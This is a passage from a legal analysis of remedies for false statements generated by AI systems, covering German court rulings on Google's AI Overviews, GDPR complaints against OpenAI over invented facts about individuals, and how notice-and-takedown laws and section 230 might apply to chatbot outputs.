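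The judges held that Google could have checked the summaries against its own sources and had not done so even after the complaint. They did not examine in detail what the notice had proved. If Google had checked the law firm's article, it would have found no basis there for claiming that the publishers had ties to the other companies, though the article could not rule out such ties.

Google also bore the burden of proof. When a factual claim seriously damages someone's reputation, German law generally requires whoever made it to show that it is true. The judges held that reviews by unknown users did not prove the claim true. The publishers had also given the court a sworn statement that they had no ties to the two companies, and Google offered no substantial evidence against it.

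This rule would help someone like Jonathan Turley, who has no documents to disprove an invented incident, because in a German court the company would have to find support for the accusation. But the rule applies after someone sues, and it does not set how much proof a complainant must send with the first letter.

Google could not avoid liability by calling the AI Overview's main accusation an opinion. The judges agreed that "known for dubious business practices" was largely a value judgment, which German law protects even if it is harsh or unreasonable. But the opinion rested on a false connection with other companies. The judges also gave it less weight because an algorithm had produced it, so it expressed nobody's belief, and because it mainly served Google's business.

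The publishers lost on two statements. The first was that they worked with a particular debt collector. The judges did not consider this damaging enough to shift the burden of proof, and the publishers' sworn statement did not address it. The second was that they sold subscriptions and collected debts in a dubious way. The judges found this in neither summary, although the 20 January summary, as reproduced in LG München I, ends by describing exactly such a scam.

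### Why a better summary did not end the case

The later summary, which warned against confusing the shop with another company, was a better correction than the error message OpenAI used for Hood. Google said a machine-learning revision had removed the old text, and argued that there was therefore no risk of repetition and no urgent need for an order.

In German law, a violation normally creates a presumption that the violator will repeat it. The violator usually rebuts that presumption by signing an undertaking to stop and to pay a penalty for any breach. The lawyer's letter of 2 February asked Google for one, but Google never signed. The judges also noted that AI Overviews vary. By Google's own account, nobody could reliably rule out that its algorithms would produce the accusations again.

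This is a sound way to treat a system that sometimes repeats a false output, although the judgment mentions no tests of how often the old accusations still appeared.

The standard is also hard to meet. Few developers could guarantee that a model will never repeat a claim, and even a long series of clean tests might not have satisfied these judges. Google could have ended the dispute by signing, but would then have risked a penalty if the falsehood returned. The order is somewhat less strict than it looks, because German courts fine a company for breaking an injunction only if it was at fault. Google should therefore avoid a fine if an accusation reappears despite every reasonable precaution.

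The injunction covers the listed claims as they appeared in the two summaries. German courts usually extend such an order to rewordings that mean essentially the same thing, so Google can't avoid it by letting the AI rephrase the accusation. An unrelated new accusation would probably need a new complaint.

The judges refused to limit the order to Germany, because courts elsewhere in the EU must recognise it. They also held that Google could not rely on the EU protection for companies that host other people's content, because it was doing more than hosting.

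### Other German courts and the appeal

In September 2025, Hamburg Regional Court issued a preliminary order against xAI over its chatbot Grok's claim that the campaign group Campact received taxpayers' money. The court treated the claim as xAI's own because it appeared on Grok's account on X. The case was easier than the Munich one because Grok posts under its own name rather than within a page of search results.

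The Frankfurt Regional Court considered a claim over an AI Overview on 10 September 2025. According to PPC Land, the court accepted that a factually wrong summary could unlawfully obstruct someone's business, but dismissed the claim because the summary was not false. The Munich judges, by contrast, had clear evidence of a false statement.

Four days after the Munich ruling, a Berlin court took a view more favourable to Google. A perfume maker had complained that Google's AI texts recommended cheaper imitations of its scents. *KI Flash* (2026), a commentary by the law firm SKW Schwarz, explains that the court saw the texts as a search format and held that Google was not using the perfume maker's trade marks itself. The two outcomes are compatible, because the texts in the Berlin case stayed close to the linked pages and trade mark infringement depends on whether a company uses the brand in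 its own marketing. The two courts' accounts of Google's control are harder to reconcile. The Berlin court found that Google did not steer the content of the texts, according to the extract in Beckmann's *LG Berlin II* (2026), whereas the Munich judges stressed that only Google could influence the algorithms.

Google plans to appeal the Munich ruling, as So reported in *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (2026) on 15 June. Google said the case concerned "specific and narrow errors", not the basic way AI Overviews work. That announcement is the latest reported step. An appeal would go to the Higher Regional Court in Munich, whose decision would be final in these preliminary proceedings. For the BGH to decide whether its autocomplete rule covers AI summaries, this dispute or a similar one would have to go through a full trial and appeal.

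## The Holmen complaint and the right to correct personal data

Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public role, asked ChatGPT who he was. It answered that he had murdered two of his sons, aged 7 and 10, in Trondheim in December 2020, had tried to kill a third and was serving 21 years in prison. None of this happened, and nobody has ever accused him of a crime, according to noyb (2025), a privacy group in Vienna. The group filed a complaint on his behalf with Norway's data protection authority on 20 March 2025.

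Holmen would have struggled to sue for defamation, because the complaint mentions no one other than Holmen who read the answer. The EU's data protection law, which Norway also applies, gives people a right to have inaccurate data about them corrected, whether or not anyone else has seen it.

### What OpenAI told the complainants

Some details in the murder story were true. Holmen comes from Trondheim and has three sons, and the age gap between the sons in the story was close to a real one. Some of this could be coincidence, since Trondheim is one of Norway's largest cities, but the matches make it hard to argue that ChatGPT was describing nobody in particular.

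Holmen complained to OpenAI and received what noyb calls a template answer. ChatGPT stopped producing the story after an update, according to a TechCrunch report excerpted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *OpenAI faces GDPR complaint over ChatGPT’s defamatory AI hallucinations*. noyb linked the change to the fact that ChatGPT now searches the web when someone asks about a person. It still worried that the model might have retained the falsehood and could repeat it when answering without a search.

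The complaint asks the authority to order OpenAI to delete the false output, which still existed in a saved conversation, and to "fine-tune" its model (train it further) until it gave accurate results about Holmen. Deleting one saved chat is easy but would protect him very little. The group also wants a temporary restriction on the use of his data while the authority investigates, and suggests a fine.

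An earlier complaint concerned a much milder error. In April 2024, noyb complained to the Austrian authority that ChatGPT repeatedly gave the wrong date of birth for a public figure (*ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can’t correct it*, 2024). Meyer (2024) identified him as Max Schrems, noyb's founder, in *Meta archnemesis turns his attention to OpenAI’s ‘hallucinations’*. OpenAI refused to correct or erase the date and said that correction was impossible. According to noyb, OpenAI said it could block the date on prompts such as his name, but only by blocking everything else about him too.

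OpenAI also blocked output about other people who invoked their data rights. ChatGPT had told users that Alexander Hanff, a privacy campaigner, was dead. Binns and Edwards recount that when he asked for erasure, OpenAI apparently filtered his name, and he responded by demanding that it delete GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 entirely. Olejnik, a privacy researcher, asked what data OpenAI held about him and where it came from. At one point OpenAI tried to comply by stopping ChatGPT from generating anything about him, which didn't answer his question.

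OpenAI presented the Schrems case as a choice between giving a wrong birth date and giving no information about him. ChatGPT could instead have said it didn't know the date, as it could have with Adam Kalai's birthday, and still answered questions about Schrems's work.

### What the regulation requires

The European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (GDPR, 2016) places its duties on the "controller", the company or person that decides why and how to process personal data. Several of its articles are relevant to false outputs.

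| Article | What the controller must do | When |
|---|---|---|
| 5(1)(d) | Keep personal data accurate, and take "every reasonable step" to correct or erase inaccurate data without delay | Always, even if nobody complains |
| 16 | Correct inaccurate data and complete incomplete data | Without undue delay after a request |
| 17 | Erase data, for example if the controller has processed it unlawfully | Without undue delay after a request, unless an exception such as freedom of expression applies |
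| 18 | Stop using disputed data, apart from storing it | On request, while the controller checks its accuracy |
| 19 | Tell each recipient of the data about the correction, erasure or restriction | Afterwards, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort |
| 12(3) | Tell the person what it has done about a request | Within one month, or up to three if the requests are complex or numerous |

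Article 12(3) gives a controller one month to reply to a request. The controller must correct the data "without undue delay", which could mean before or after that month ends. If it refuses the request, it must give its reasons within the month and mention the right to complain to an authority. A template letter sent on time could therefore still fail to meet these requirements.

Holmen's complaint alleges only a breach of Article 5(1)(d), the accuracy principle. This lets the authority decide whether OpenAI did enough to keep its data accurate without first deciding whether his message was a valid request for correction under Article 16. Recital 10 of the European Union's *Forordning (EU) 2025/2518* (2025), a new regulation on GDPR procedure, makes clear that people relying on Article 16 need to ask the company first.

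Article 19 comes closer than the American retraction statutes to requiring companies to inform people who have already been misled. A user who received a false answer is arguably a recipient, as is a company that received it through OpenAI's API. If European law had governed MacIsaac's case, Google might have had to tell the concert organisers that its summary was wrong. But the exception for impossibility is wide, because a company without logs can say that it has no way to find those people.

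None of these duties depends on fault. An authority could order OpenAI to correct an answer even if OpenAI led the industry in preventing errors, a point that helped it win *Walters*. Fault does matter for fines and compensation. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that an authority can fine a company only for an intentional or negligent breach. Someone who wants compensation must prove actual damage, which can include distress, and the company is not liable if it proves that it was in no way responsible.

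The falsehood also does not have to harm anyone's reputation. A wrong birthday, for example, counts as inaccurate data. But the GDPR protects only living people, as is clear from the glossary in *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026), a report by Ireland's Data Protection Commission. Wolf River Electric and the publishers in Munich therefore could not have used it to protect their companies' reputations.

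OpenAI could argue about what "accurate" means, because the GDPR judges accuracy by the purpose of the data. In *Nowak*, a 2017 case about a trainee accountant's exam script, the Court of Justice held that a candidate can't use the right of correction to fix his wrong answers, because the script was meant to record what he knew and did so accurately. OpenAI might say that ChatGPT exists to predict likely words and that its answer about Holmen was a genuine prediction. The comparison is weak, because wrong answers help an examiner assess what a candidate knows, but people who ask ChatGPT about Holmen want facts about him.

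A task force of European data protection authorities took much the same view in May 2024. It thought users were likely to treat ChatGPT's statements about people as accurate, and said that OpenAI must comply with the accuracy principle in any case. It also ruled out technical impossibility as an excuse. But it suggested only that OpenAI explain how ChatGPT produces its answers and warn users that it can make things up. Binns and Edwards considered both measures inadequate, because people will believe models more as they improve and as companies build them into search engines.

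### Whether the weights contain personal data

An order to retrain a model is easier to justify if its weights contain personal data, and European data protection authorities have disagreed about whether they do. Hamburg's authority concluded in a July 2024 discussion paper that large language models store no personal data. On this view, nobody can demand that a model itself be corrected, though training it on personal data must still be lawful.

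According to Binns and Edwards, the paper relied partly on how models split text into tokens. A model might store "Müller" as the fragments "Mü" and "ller", neither of which identifies anybody. Binns and Edwards reply that GPT-4 has a single token for "Müller". More importantly, they argue, a model represents "Müller" differently after "Thomas" than after "Gerd", the first names of two famous German footballers, so the representation in context can single out one man.

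Hamburg's authority also argued that training turns text into abstract mathematics and so loses the link to particular people. But encryption makes text unreadable too, and an encrypted medical file is still personal data for whoever holds the key. Similarly, anyone who can run a model can get readable statements about people out of it. Finally, the authority argued that a model learns only patterns of language. Binns and Edwards point out that such a pattern can be a fact about someone, as when the words "2008 US Presidential Election winner" tend to come before "Obama".

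They accept part of the Hamburg view. If a model's training data contained nothing about a woman called Mia Müller, the model may still write that she lied, because "Mia" and "Müller" have each appeared near "lied" in texts about other people. In that case, its weights hold no information about her. This could describe part of Holmen's case, since he had no public profile and no text calling him a murderer could have existed before ChatGPT wrote one.

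The European Data Protection Board, where national authorities coordinate their work, took a middle position in December 2024. Its Opinion 28/2024, requested by the Irish authority, said that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. A developer can treat the model as anonymous only if there is an insignificant likelihood that anyone could extract the personal data used in training, or obtain it through queries, even by accident. Authorities are to judge each model separately, based on the developer's documentation. A general chatbot that readily answers questions about named people would probably fail this test for at least some of them.

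France's authority followed the same approach in 2025 and said that the GDPR will often apply to models trained on personal data, because they can memorise it. The question remains unsettled. In *Notat vedrørende AI-modellers anonymitet og statslige dataanvarliges databeskyttelsesretlige forpligtelser*, the Danish state's IT agency, Statens It, concluded that public bodies could lawfully use Microsoft's Copilot for certain tasks, but said this was open to some doubt because courts and authorities had not yet decided any cases on the point.

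### Why the answer matters more than the weights

Even if Hamburg's authority is right about weights, OpenAI still has duties about what ChatGPT writes. Its servers generated text about a named man and sent it to a user, and the GDPR's definition of processing covers using and disclosing information. Information doesn't have to be true to be personal data. Otherwise, the Article 16 right to correct inaccurate personal data would never apply. Hamburg's authority accepted in its paper that people can demand the correction or erasure of a system's outputs. Opinion 28/2024 is consistent with this, since it applies the GDPR to personal data that a company processes while running a model, even if the model is anonymous.

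Some false outputs may fall outside data protection law. In *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals* (October 2026), Jansen suggested that whether an invented statement about an identifiable person is personal data depends on whether it appears fictional or factual. A user who asks for a crime story about his neighbour gets fiction, much like the invented robber Brian Lee in US defamation law. Holmen, however, asked a factual question and received what looked like a news report.

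This reading also weakens OpenAI's claim that it couldn't correct Schrems's birthday. The duty concerns the answer, and a developer can change an answer without changing the model's weights, for instance by having the system retrieve a reliable page or by adding an instruction for questions about that date. The accuracy principle requires every reasonable step, not a guarantee that the falsehood will never return. A developer could meet that standard by measuring how often the falsehood recurs and reducing that rate as far as is reasonable. Blocking someone's name completely is harder to defend as correction under Article 16, because it doesn't replace the false statement with an accurate one.

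The dispute over whether weights contain personal data still matters in some situations. If they do, a website that only hosts copies of a model is processing that data, even though it never runs the model. An authority would also have a stronger basis for ordering a developer to retrain or delete a model. If they don't, responsibility falls mainly on whoever runs the model, which could be a small deployer that can't retrain it.

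### What a complainant has to prove

The Court of Justice set out the standard of proof for search engines in December 2022, in *TE and RE v. Google* (C-460/20). Two managers of investment companies asked Google to stop showing certain articles when people searched for their names. The articles criticised their companies' business model, and the managers said the criticism was false. Google refused because it couldn't tell whether they were right.

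The Court held that the person requesting removal must show that the information, or a significant part of it, is manifestly inaccurate. He need only supply evidence that he can reasonably be expected to find, and he doesn't have to win a lawsuit against the publisher first. Google doesn't have to investigate the facts or ask the publisher for its side. It must remove the link if the evidence makes the inaccuracy obvious. Otherwise it can refuse, and the person can take the dispute to an authority or a court. When the managers' case returned to Germany, the Federal Court of Justice found that they had not met this standard and refused in 2023 to order Google to remove the links to the articles.

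Holmen could probably meet the standard with an extract from the criminal register and evidence that his sons are alive, and Schrems could meet it with a passport. Turley would again have more trouble because he lacks such documents. OpenAI's procedure for correction requests also relies on the complainant's evidence and broadly follows the Court's rule for search engines.

It isn't clear that a developer should benefit from that rule because, as in the Munich case, withdrawing an invented answer doesn't hide anyone else's article. Article 5(2) of the GDPR also requires controllers to be able to show that they comply with the accuracy principle, which suggests that OpenAI should have some evidence of a murder conviction before ChatGPT reports one. The case for applying *TE and RE* directly is much stronger if a chatbot has accurately summarised a newspaper article that the complainant disputes.

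The Court also held that if Google learns that someone has started legal proceedings over the accuracy of a page, it must add a warning about the proceedings to its search results. A chatbot could usefully do the same for a disputed article, so that users know of the dispute before a court resolves it. But if an accusation has no source, a warning would only spread it further.

### Hosting protection after *Russmedia*

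EU law protects companies that host other people's content from liability until they know that it is illegal. Developers have a weak claim to this protection anyway, because it covers content that users provide, and Binns and Edwards note that the users of a language model provide only their prompts. The Munich judges had already denied Google this protection.

On 2 December 2025 the Court of Justice went further in *Russmedia* (C-492/23). An advertisement on a Romanian online marketplace had falsely presented a woman as offering sexual services and used her photographs and telephone number. The marketplace's operator removed it within an hour of her complaint, but other websites had already copied it. The Court held that the operator was a controller of the data in the advertisement and couldn't use the legal protection for hosting services to avoid its duties under the GDPR. It also held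 that the operator should have identified advertisements containing sensitive data before publishing them and checked that the advertiser was the person shown or had that person's explicit consent.

Even a developer that a court treated as a host would therefore still have to comply with the accuracy principle. The ruling also shows that acting quickly after a notice isn't always enough under the GDPR, but it falls well short of requiring developers to check every chatbot answer in advance. The case involved sensitive data, which includes information about a person's sex life, and advertisements that the marketplace could hold back until it had checked them. A false criminal record comes under a separate article with its own restrictions. The Court's reasoning would apply most naturally to a false answer about someone's health or sex life, although there would be no advertiser to verify because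 no user posts the answer.

### The Irish authority and the Italian fine

Enforcing these rights against OpenAI now depends mostly on Ireland's data protection authority. A company that operates in several European countries normally deals with one lead authority, in the country of its main establishment, and that authority generally decides the case. People in Norway can still deal with their own authority throughout the case, as the Norwegian government's *Forslag til endringer i personopplysningsloven* explains.

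Noyb, the group behind Holmen's complaint, tried to avoid this by naming only OpenAI's American company. It argued that the Dublin office had no real power over the model, noting that it had found only 22 employees there on LinkedIn, mostly in sales and customer support. The argument failed, and noyb's case log shows that the Irish authority had taken the lead by 30 June 2025. The log still listed the complaint as pending in about November 2026.

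Schrems's complaint followed the same route. The Austrian authority first tried to settle it, then concluded in September 2024 that it could not decide the case alone. Ireland's Data Protection Commission passed the complaint to a complaint-handling unit in January 2025, according to noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*. noyb's *Artificial Intelligence* listed it as pending in about October 2026, nearly two and a half years after filing. The Data Protection Commission describes a large increase in its voluntary consultations with companies before they launch AI products, but its chapter of observations on AI has no heading for accuracy or correction.

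Italy's data protection authority acted much faster. It briefly banned ChatGPT in 2023, partly because the chatbot gave inaccurate answers about people. In November 2024 it fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered a six-month public information campaign, but this decision was later overturned. The violations it listed concerned an unreported data breach, the legal basis for training, transparency, age checks and an earlier order that OpenAI had not carried out. Accuracy was not among them, so Holmen could have learned little from the decision even if it had stood.

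On 18 March 2026 the Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled the whole decision because the Italian authority no longer had the power to make it. Ireland had recognised OpenAI's Dublin company as its European establishment on 15 February 2024, during the Italian proceedings. The Italian authority argued that it could still punish violations that had ended before that date. The court disagreed and held that the entire case should have gone to Ireland. It did not consider whether OpenAI had broken the law. In its June commentary *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order* (2026), the law firm ADVANT Nctm described the Italian case as closed for now and expected the Irish authority to take up the merits.

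That may not be possible for everything OpenAI did before 2024. *Establish, Then Escape?*, a critique published on the European Law Blog, argues that Ireland had no connection with conduct that ended before the Irish company gained its status, so perhaps no authority can now punish that conduct. This gap should matter less for false outputs, because if a model still repeats a falsehood, or its developer still refuses to correct it, the violation continues and Ireland can clearly act.

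The relevant GDPR articles may stay as they are. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR in its Digital Omnibus package. The proposal would change the definition of personal data and make it easier to refuse abusive requests for access, but it would not change the accuracy principle or Articles 16, 17 and 19. In June 2026 ADVANT Nctm still treated the outcome of the package as open. A narrower definition might help developers argue that weights contain no personal data, but it would do little to help them argue the same about an answer that gives Holmen's full name.

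Holmen doesn't have to wait for the Irish data protection authority, because Article 79 of the GDPR also lets people sue a controller in the courts of the country where they live. He would have to bear the cost and the risk of losing, which complaining to an authority is supposed to spare him, but a court could be much faster, as it was for the publishers in Munich.

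## Notice-and-takedown laws

Websites that carry other people's posts have handled complaints about specific items since the 1990s. Under a notice-and-takedown law, a complainant identifies an item, and the website must remove it or risk a penalty or the loss of legal protection. A developer has a weak claim to that protection for text its own model generates, and the Munich judges denied it to Google. But these laws contain detailed rules on how to report an item, how quickly a company must respond and what happens to people who send false reports. A rule for AI companies could include some of these provisions.

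### Copyright notices in the United States

Section 512 of the US Copyright Act protects a website from paying damages when its users upload infringing material. To qualify, the website must name an agent to receive notices, have a policy of closing the accounts of repeat infringers, and remove what a valid notice identifies. The statute, as printed in govinfo's *Title 17—Copyrights*, requires a notice to include:

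- the signature of the copyright owner or a representative
- the work that the sender says someone has infringed
- the infringing material, with enough information for the website to find it
- the sender's contact details
- a statement that the sender believes in good faith that the use is unauthorised
- a statement that the notice is accurate and, under penalty of perjury, that the sender may act for the owner

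An incomplete notice doesn't give the website knowledge of the infringement. But if the notice identifies the work and the material and includes contact details, the website can disregard it only after promptly trying to contact the sender or otherwise helping to complete the notice. Google took three weeks to ask the Munich publishers for more information, which probably wouldn't have counted as prompt.

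After removing the material, the website must tell the user who uploaded it. The user can send a counter-notice, stating under penalty of perjury that the removal was a mistake and agreeing to be sued in a US federal court. The website forwards the counter-notice to the complainant. Without having to decide who is right, it then restores the material 10 to 14 business days after receiving the counter-notice, unless the complainant sues first.

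Anyone who knowingly makes a material misrepresentation in a notice or counter-notice must pay the damages and legal fees it causes. The word "knowingly" makes this penalty hard to apply. In 2007, Universal Music had YouTube take down a mother's 29-second video of her toddler dancing to a Prince song. She sued, and a federal appeals court held in *Lenz v. Universal Music* that Universal had to consider whether the video was fair use. But the court also held that Universal would not be liable if it honestly believed the video wasn't fair use, even if that belief was unreasonable. The case lasted about a decade and ended in a settlement.

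A website may also ignore a notice. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 512 of Title 17* explains that compliance is always voluntary and brings only protection from liability. That protection is useful only if the website would otherwise be liable, and on 25 March 2026 the US Supreme Court made such liability much less likely. Music companies had sued Cox, an internet provider, after a monitoring firm sent it reports of more than 160,000 alleged infringements by its customers, according to Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026). The Court held that Cox wasn't liable, because it had neither induced the infringement nor offered a service tailored to it, according to SCOTUSblog's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026).

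Justice Sotomayor agreed with the result but wrote that the majority's reasoning "consigns" the safe harbour "to obsolescence", as quoted in Goodwin's *Supreme Court Scales Back Copyright Contributory Liability for Online Services* (2026). The law firm Perkins Coie, however, expects most companies to keep following section 512 as an extra layer of protection, according to its *Supreme Court Narrows Contributory Copyright Infringement Liability for Service Providers*. A safe harbour for false outputs could also fall into disuse, since developers would have little reason to follow its steps unless ignoring a notice could make them liable. *Cox* shouldn't reduce that risk of liability much, because it concerned copying by customers, whereas a developer's own system writes the falsehood.

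### The EU's Digital Services Act

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) covers every kind of illegal content, including defamation. Article 16 requires any company that stores material for its users to give people an easy electronic way to report illegal content. Hannes Snellman's *Art. 16 DSA* lists the elements of a good notice: a reasoned explanation of why the material is illegal, its exact location (such as a web address), the sender's name and email address, and a statement that the sender believes in good faith that the notice is accurate and complete.

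A host that learns of illegal content keeps its protection from liability only if it acts quickly. A notice gives the host that knowledge only if it would let a diligent host see that the item is illegal "without a detailed legal examination". If someone had posted ChatGPT's murder story about Arve Hjalmar Holmen on Facebook, a notice with the documents that could disprove it in a data protection complaint would almost certainly meet this test too. A bare denial like the Munich publishers' might well fail it.

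The host must confirm that it received the notice, decide in a timely and objective way, and tell the sender the outcome and how to challenge it. Such a rule would have helped Brian Hood, who says OpenAI at first ignored his lawyers' letter.

Article 17 requires the host to send the user who posted the material a statement of reasons, which sets out the restriction, the facts and the legal or contractual ground for it, any use of automation, and how to appeal. Under Article 20, all but the smallest online platforms must also let both the poster and the person who sent the notice complain internally, free of charge, for at least six months after a decision. The platform can't rely on software alone to decide these complaints.

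Article 23 requires platforms to warn anyone who frequently sends manifestly unfounded notices, and then to stop processing that person's notices for a reasonable period. The platform has to consider how many unfounded notices the person sent, what share of their total these made up, how serious the abuse was and, where possible, what the person intended. This seems more practical than the American penalty, because the platform can apply it without a lawsuit. It would also help with the rich or obsessive complainants Volokh worries about, but not with someone who lies only once.

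### The Take It Down Act

The U.S. *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) covers intimate images published without the subject's consent, including AI-generated ones that a reasonable person couldn't tell from real photographs. A person shown in an image can send the platform a signed request with contact details, enough information to find the image, and a brief statement that they did not consent. The platform then has 48 hours to remove the image and make reasonable efforts to find and remove "any known identical copies".

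The wording about copies is awkward because a platform hardly needs to search for a copy it already knows about. Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026) describes parts of this duty as uncertain. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the rule, reads it broadly. According to its business guide, victims don't have to report duplicates, and the platform must find them. The FTC also suggests, but doesn't require, hashing to stop an image from returning. A platform can store the hash of a removed image, which is a short code computed from the file, and block any new upload whose hash matches.

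The FTC (2026) announced that enforcement began on 19 May 2026, with civil penalties of $53,088 per violation. The agency first sent reminders to 15 large companies, including Meta, TikTok and X, and then warnings to 12 "nudify" sites, which turn a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude. The FTC said these sites appeared to offer victims no way to request removal, but stated in its letters that they were not formal findings. On 23 September the agency was still asking victims to report platforms that missed the deadline (FTC, *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images*, 2026). No FTC lawsuit under the Act appears to have been reported by then.

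The nudify sites are the closest parallel to a chatbot developer, because their own software makes the harmful content. But the removal duty covers images that appear on the site and does not stop the software from making another fake of the same woman.

The Act has no counter-notice process, and its removal rules contain no penalty for a false request. It also protects a platform that removes an image in good faith, even if the image turns out to be lawful. A cautious platform will therefore remove nearly everything that people report. That is tolerable for nude photographs, since the public rarely loses much when a platform removes one by mistake. The same rules would work poorly for statements of fact, because people who have done wrong also want to suppress true reports about themselves.

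| | Section 512 | Digital Services Act | Take It Down Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covers | Copyright infringement | All illegal content | Intimate images without consent |
| Time to act after a valid notice | "Expeditiously" | "Expeditiously", once the host knows | 48 hours |
| Can the person who posted it object? | Yes, by counter-notice | Yes, by complaint to the platform | The Act gives no procedure |
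| Other copies | The owner must report them | No general duty to look for them | Reasonable efforts to find identical ones |
| False reports | Damages if the sender knew | Platform suspends frequent offenders | No penalty in the removal rules |

### Why American hosts have no such duty for libel

Section 230 bars courts from treating an online service as the "publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provided. It has an exception for intellectual property law, which is why copyright needed its own takedown system, but none for defamation. The operator of an American website can therefore leave a user's post online even after seeing convincing proof that it is libelous.

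A federal appeals court established that reading in 1997, in *Zeran v. America Online*. Days after the Oklahoma City bombing of April 1995, someone posted advertisements on AOL for T-shirts with jokes about the dead, and told buyers to call Kenneth Zeran in Seattle. Zeran, who had nothing to do with the shirts, complained to AOL, which said it would remove the advertisement but refused to post a retraction. New versions then appeared, and at one point he was getting an abusive call about every two minutes.

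Zeran argued that section 230 protected AOL only as a publisher and that it should still be liable as a distributor, like a bookshop that keeps selling a libel after a complaint. The court rejected this because it regarded a distributor as one kind of publisher. It also reasoned that liability after notice would force AOL to investigate each complaint quickly and make a legal judgment about it, and that AOL carried far too many messages to do this well. AOL could be liable for leaving a message up but not for taking one down, so it would tend to remove whatever anyone complained about, defamatory or not, and people could use complaints to remove messages they simply disliked. Services might also stop looking for harmful messages, since knowing about them could make the services liable.

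This immunity hurts people like Zeran. In First Amendment Watch's *Eugene Volokh on Section 230, Generative AI and the First Amendment*, Volokh acknowledges that much damage to reputations has no remedy, because the person who wrote the libel may be anonymous, abroad or unable to pay.

### Section 230 and text that a model writes

Whether the immunity covers a chatbot depends on who "provided" the information. The statute treats anyone who is responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing information as a provider of it. Volokh thinks the immunity therefore doesn't cover a chatbot that composes its own answer instead of quoting a website. Justice Gorsuch suggested something similar in 2023, during the Supreme Court hearing in *Gonzalez v. Google*.

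The argument for immunity is that a model resembles a search engine that rearranges what it finds, because it learned everything it writes from other people's text and writes only in response to a user's prompt. The 2016 appeal court decision in *O'Kroley v. Fastcase* gives this argument some support. A Google search result had placed the words "indecency with a child" directly before Colin O'Kroley's name. The words came from a different case, which a legal database listed just above his. The court held that section 230 protected Google because it had only displayed extracts from somebody else's page.

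American courts often ask whether the service materially contributed to what made the content unlawful. For false outputs, the answer depends on where the falsehood came from. If a chatbot accurately summarises a false news article, the newspaper supplied the libel, and the developer has a reasonable claim to immunity. No third party supplied the murders in the story about Holmen, so an American developer's claim would be very weak. Merged identities, as in Ashley MacIsaac's case, are the hardest. Google could cite *O'Kroley*, since each fact came from a true page. But a sentence stating that MacIsaac had criminal convictions makes a connection that readers would have to make themselves if they saw two extracts side by side. The system added the defamatory part, so immunity seems the wrong result.

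Another argument for immunity, based on policy, is that developers facing lawsuits over every complaint would block too much, as the court in *Zeran* predicted for websites. This has some force, since a developer has little stake in any particular answer. However, the court was also protecting the people who posted messages, and removing a model's sentence silences nobody. The developer can also usually rewrite the sentence, while a website can't rewrite a user's post. Henderson and colleagues warn against both broad immunity and broad liability, and want the law to reward developers for investing in more reliable systems.

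AI companies have given American judges few chances to decide whether section 230 immunity covers generative AI. OpenAI didn't rely on section 230 in *Walters*, and neither did Google in its motion to dismiss Robert Starbuck's case. A 2023 bill cited by Henderson and colleagues, the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act, would have stated that the immunity doesn't cover generative AI, but that Congress ended in January 2025 without passing it.

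### How many notices are flawed

The best evidence on the *Zeran* court's prediction comes from copyright. In *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice*, Urban, Karaganis and Schofield (2016) interviewed online services and copyright owners, and examined a random sample of 1,826 takedown requests by hand. The sample came from about 108 million requests that companies, overwhelmingly Google, had shared with a public archive over six months in 2013.

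In 4.2% of the sampled requests, the targeted material clearly wasn't the work named. In 28.4%, there was a clear question about the request's validity, such as a vague description of the work or a plausible case of fair use. In the interviews, some services admitted that they removed material despite doubts because they feared liability. Few users sent counter-notices, the main safeguard against wrongful removal.

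If 1,000 reports of false outputs had the same faults, about 42 would complain about the wrong thing and about 284 would raise serious questions. If an employee needed 20 minutes to check each report, checking all 1,000 would take about 333 hours, or two months of full-time work. That is a modest amount of work for Google but a heavy load for a small deployer.

These figures are only a rough guide. Automated systems run on behalf of large copyright owners sent most of the requests, and they made mistakes typical of software, such as confusing two works with similar titles. A person who reports a falsehood about herself is unlikely to make that mistake, but she has a stronger motive to lie. The researchers also judged requests only by what was visible in them, so a request they found questionable may have been valid. Conversely, a report of a false output could look valid and still be a lie,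 because a fraudster can write a well-organised letter denying a true accusation.

A second sample in the same study, from Google's image search, may be a better comparison because individuals and small businesses sent more of the requests. About 70% of the requests raised questions, largely because one person had sent more than half of the sample. Without her requests, the share was a little over a third. A rule like Article 23 could have dealt with her requests quickly, but someone would still have had to check the other doubtful ones.

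The lack of a counter-notice is a more serious problem for AI than for hosting platforms. When YouTube removes a video, the uploader knows and has a reason to object. When a developer stops a model from making a true statement about a dishonest builder, nobody loses a post or receives a statement of reasons. The builder's next customer would have wanted the information but doesn't know that it is missing. The developer has to check the evidence itself because it can't rely on anyone else to contest the complaint.

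### From takedown to stay-down

All three laws require the complainant to say where the item is. A complainant can do this for a false web page, which a search engine can stop fetching, or for a stored AI summary, which it can delete. But if the falsehood comes from a model's weights, the complainant can only point to an answer the model has already given. Deleting that answer, as noyb requested for Holmen, would not change what the next user reads.

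Holmen needs a form of stay-down duty, because the duty has to cover future answers. A takedown duty ends once the company removes the item, while a stay-down duty continues for as long as the item could return. Section 512 requires only takedown. When a work reappears, the Copyright Office tells the owner that it may be a "different instance", which the owner would have to report again. Each answer from a model is a different instance, and the complainant never sees most of them.

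Stay-down is easiest to enforce when the returning item is an identical copy, which a hash can detect, but a model can word the same claim in many ways. Suppose that ChatGPT gives 1,000 answers about a woman in a month and that 50 of them accuse her of theft, but only two use the exact sentence she reported. A filter for that sentence would block those two and miss the other 48. A filter that judges meaning might catch 45 of the 50 but also block 2% of the 950 harmless answers, or 19. Some of those 19 might say that she was never accused of theft, which is the information she most wants people to see.

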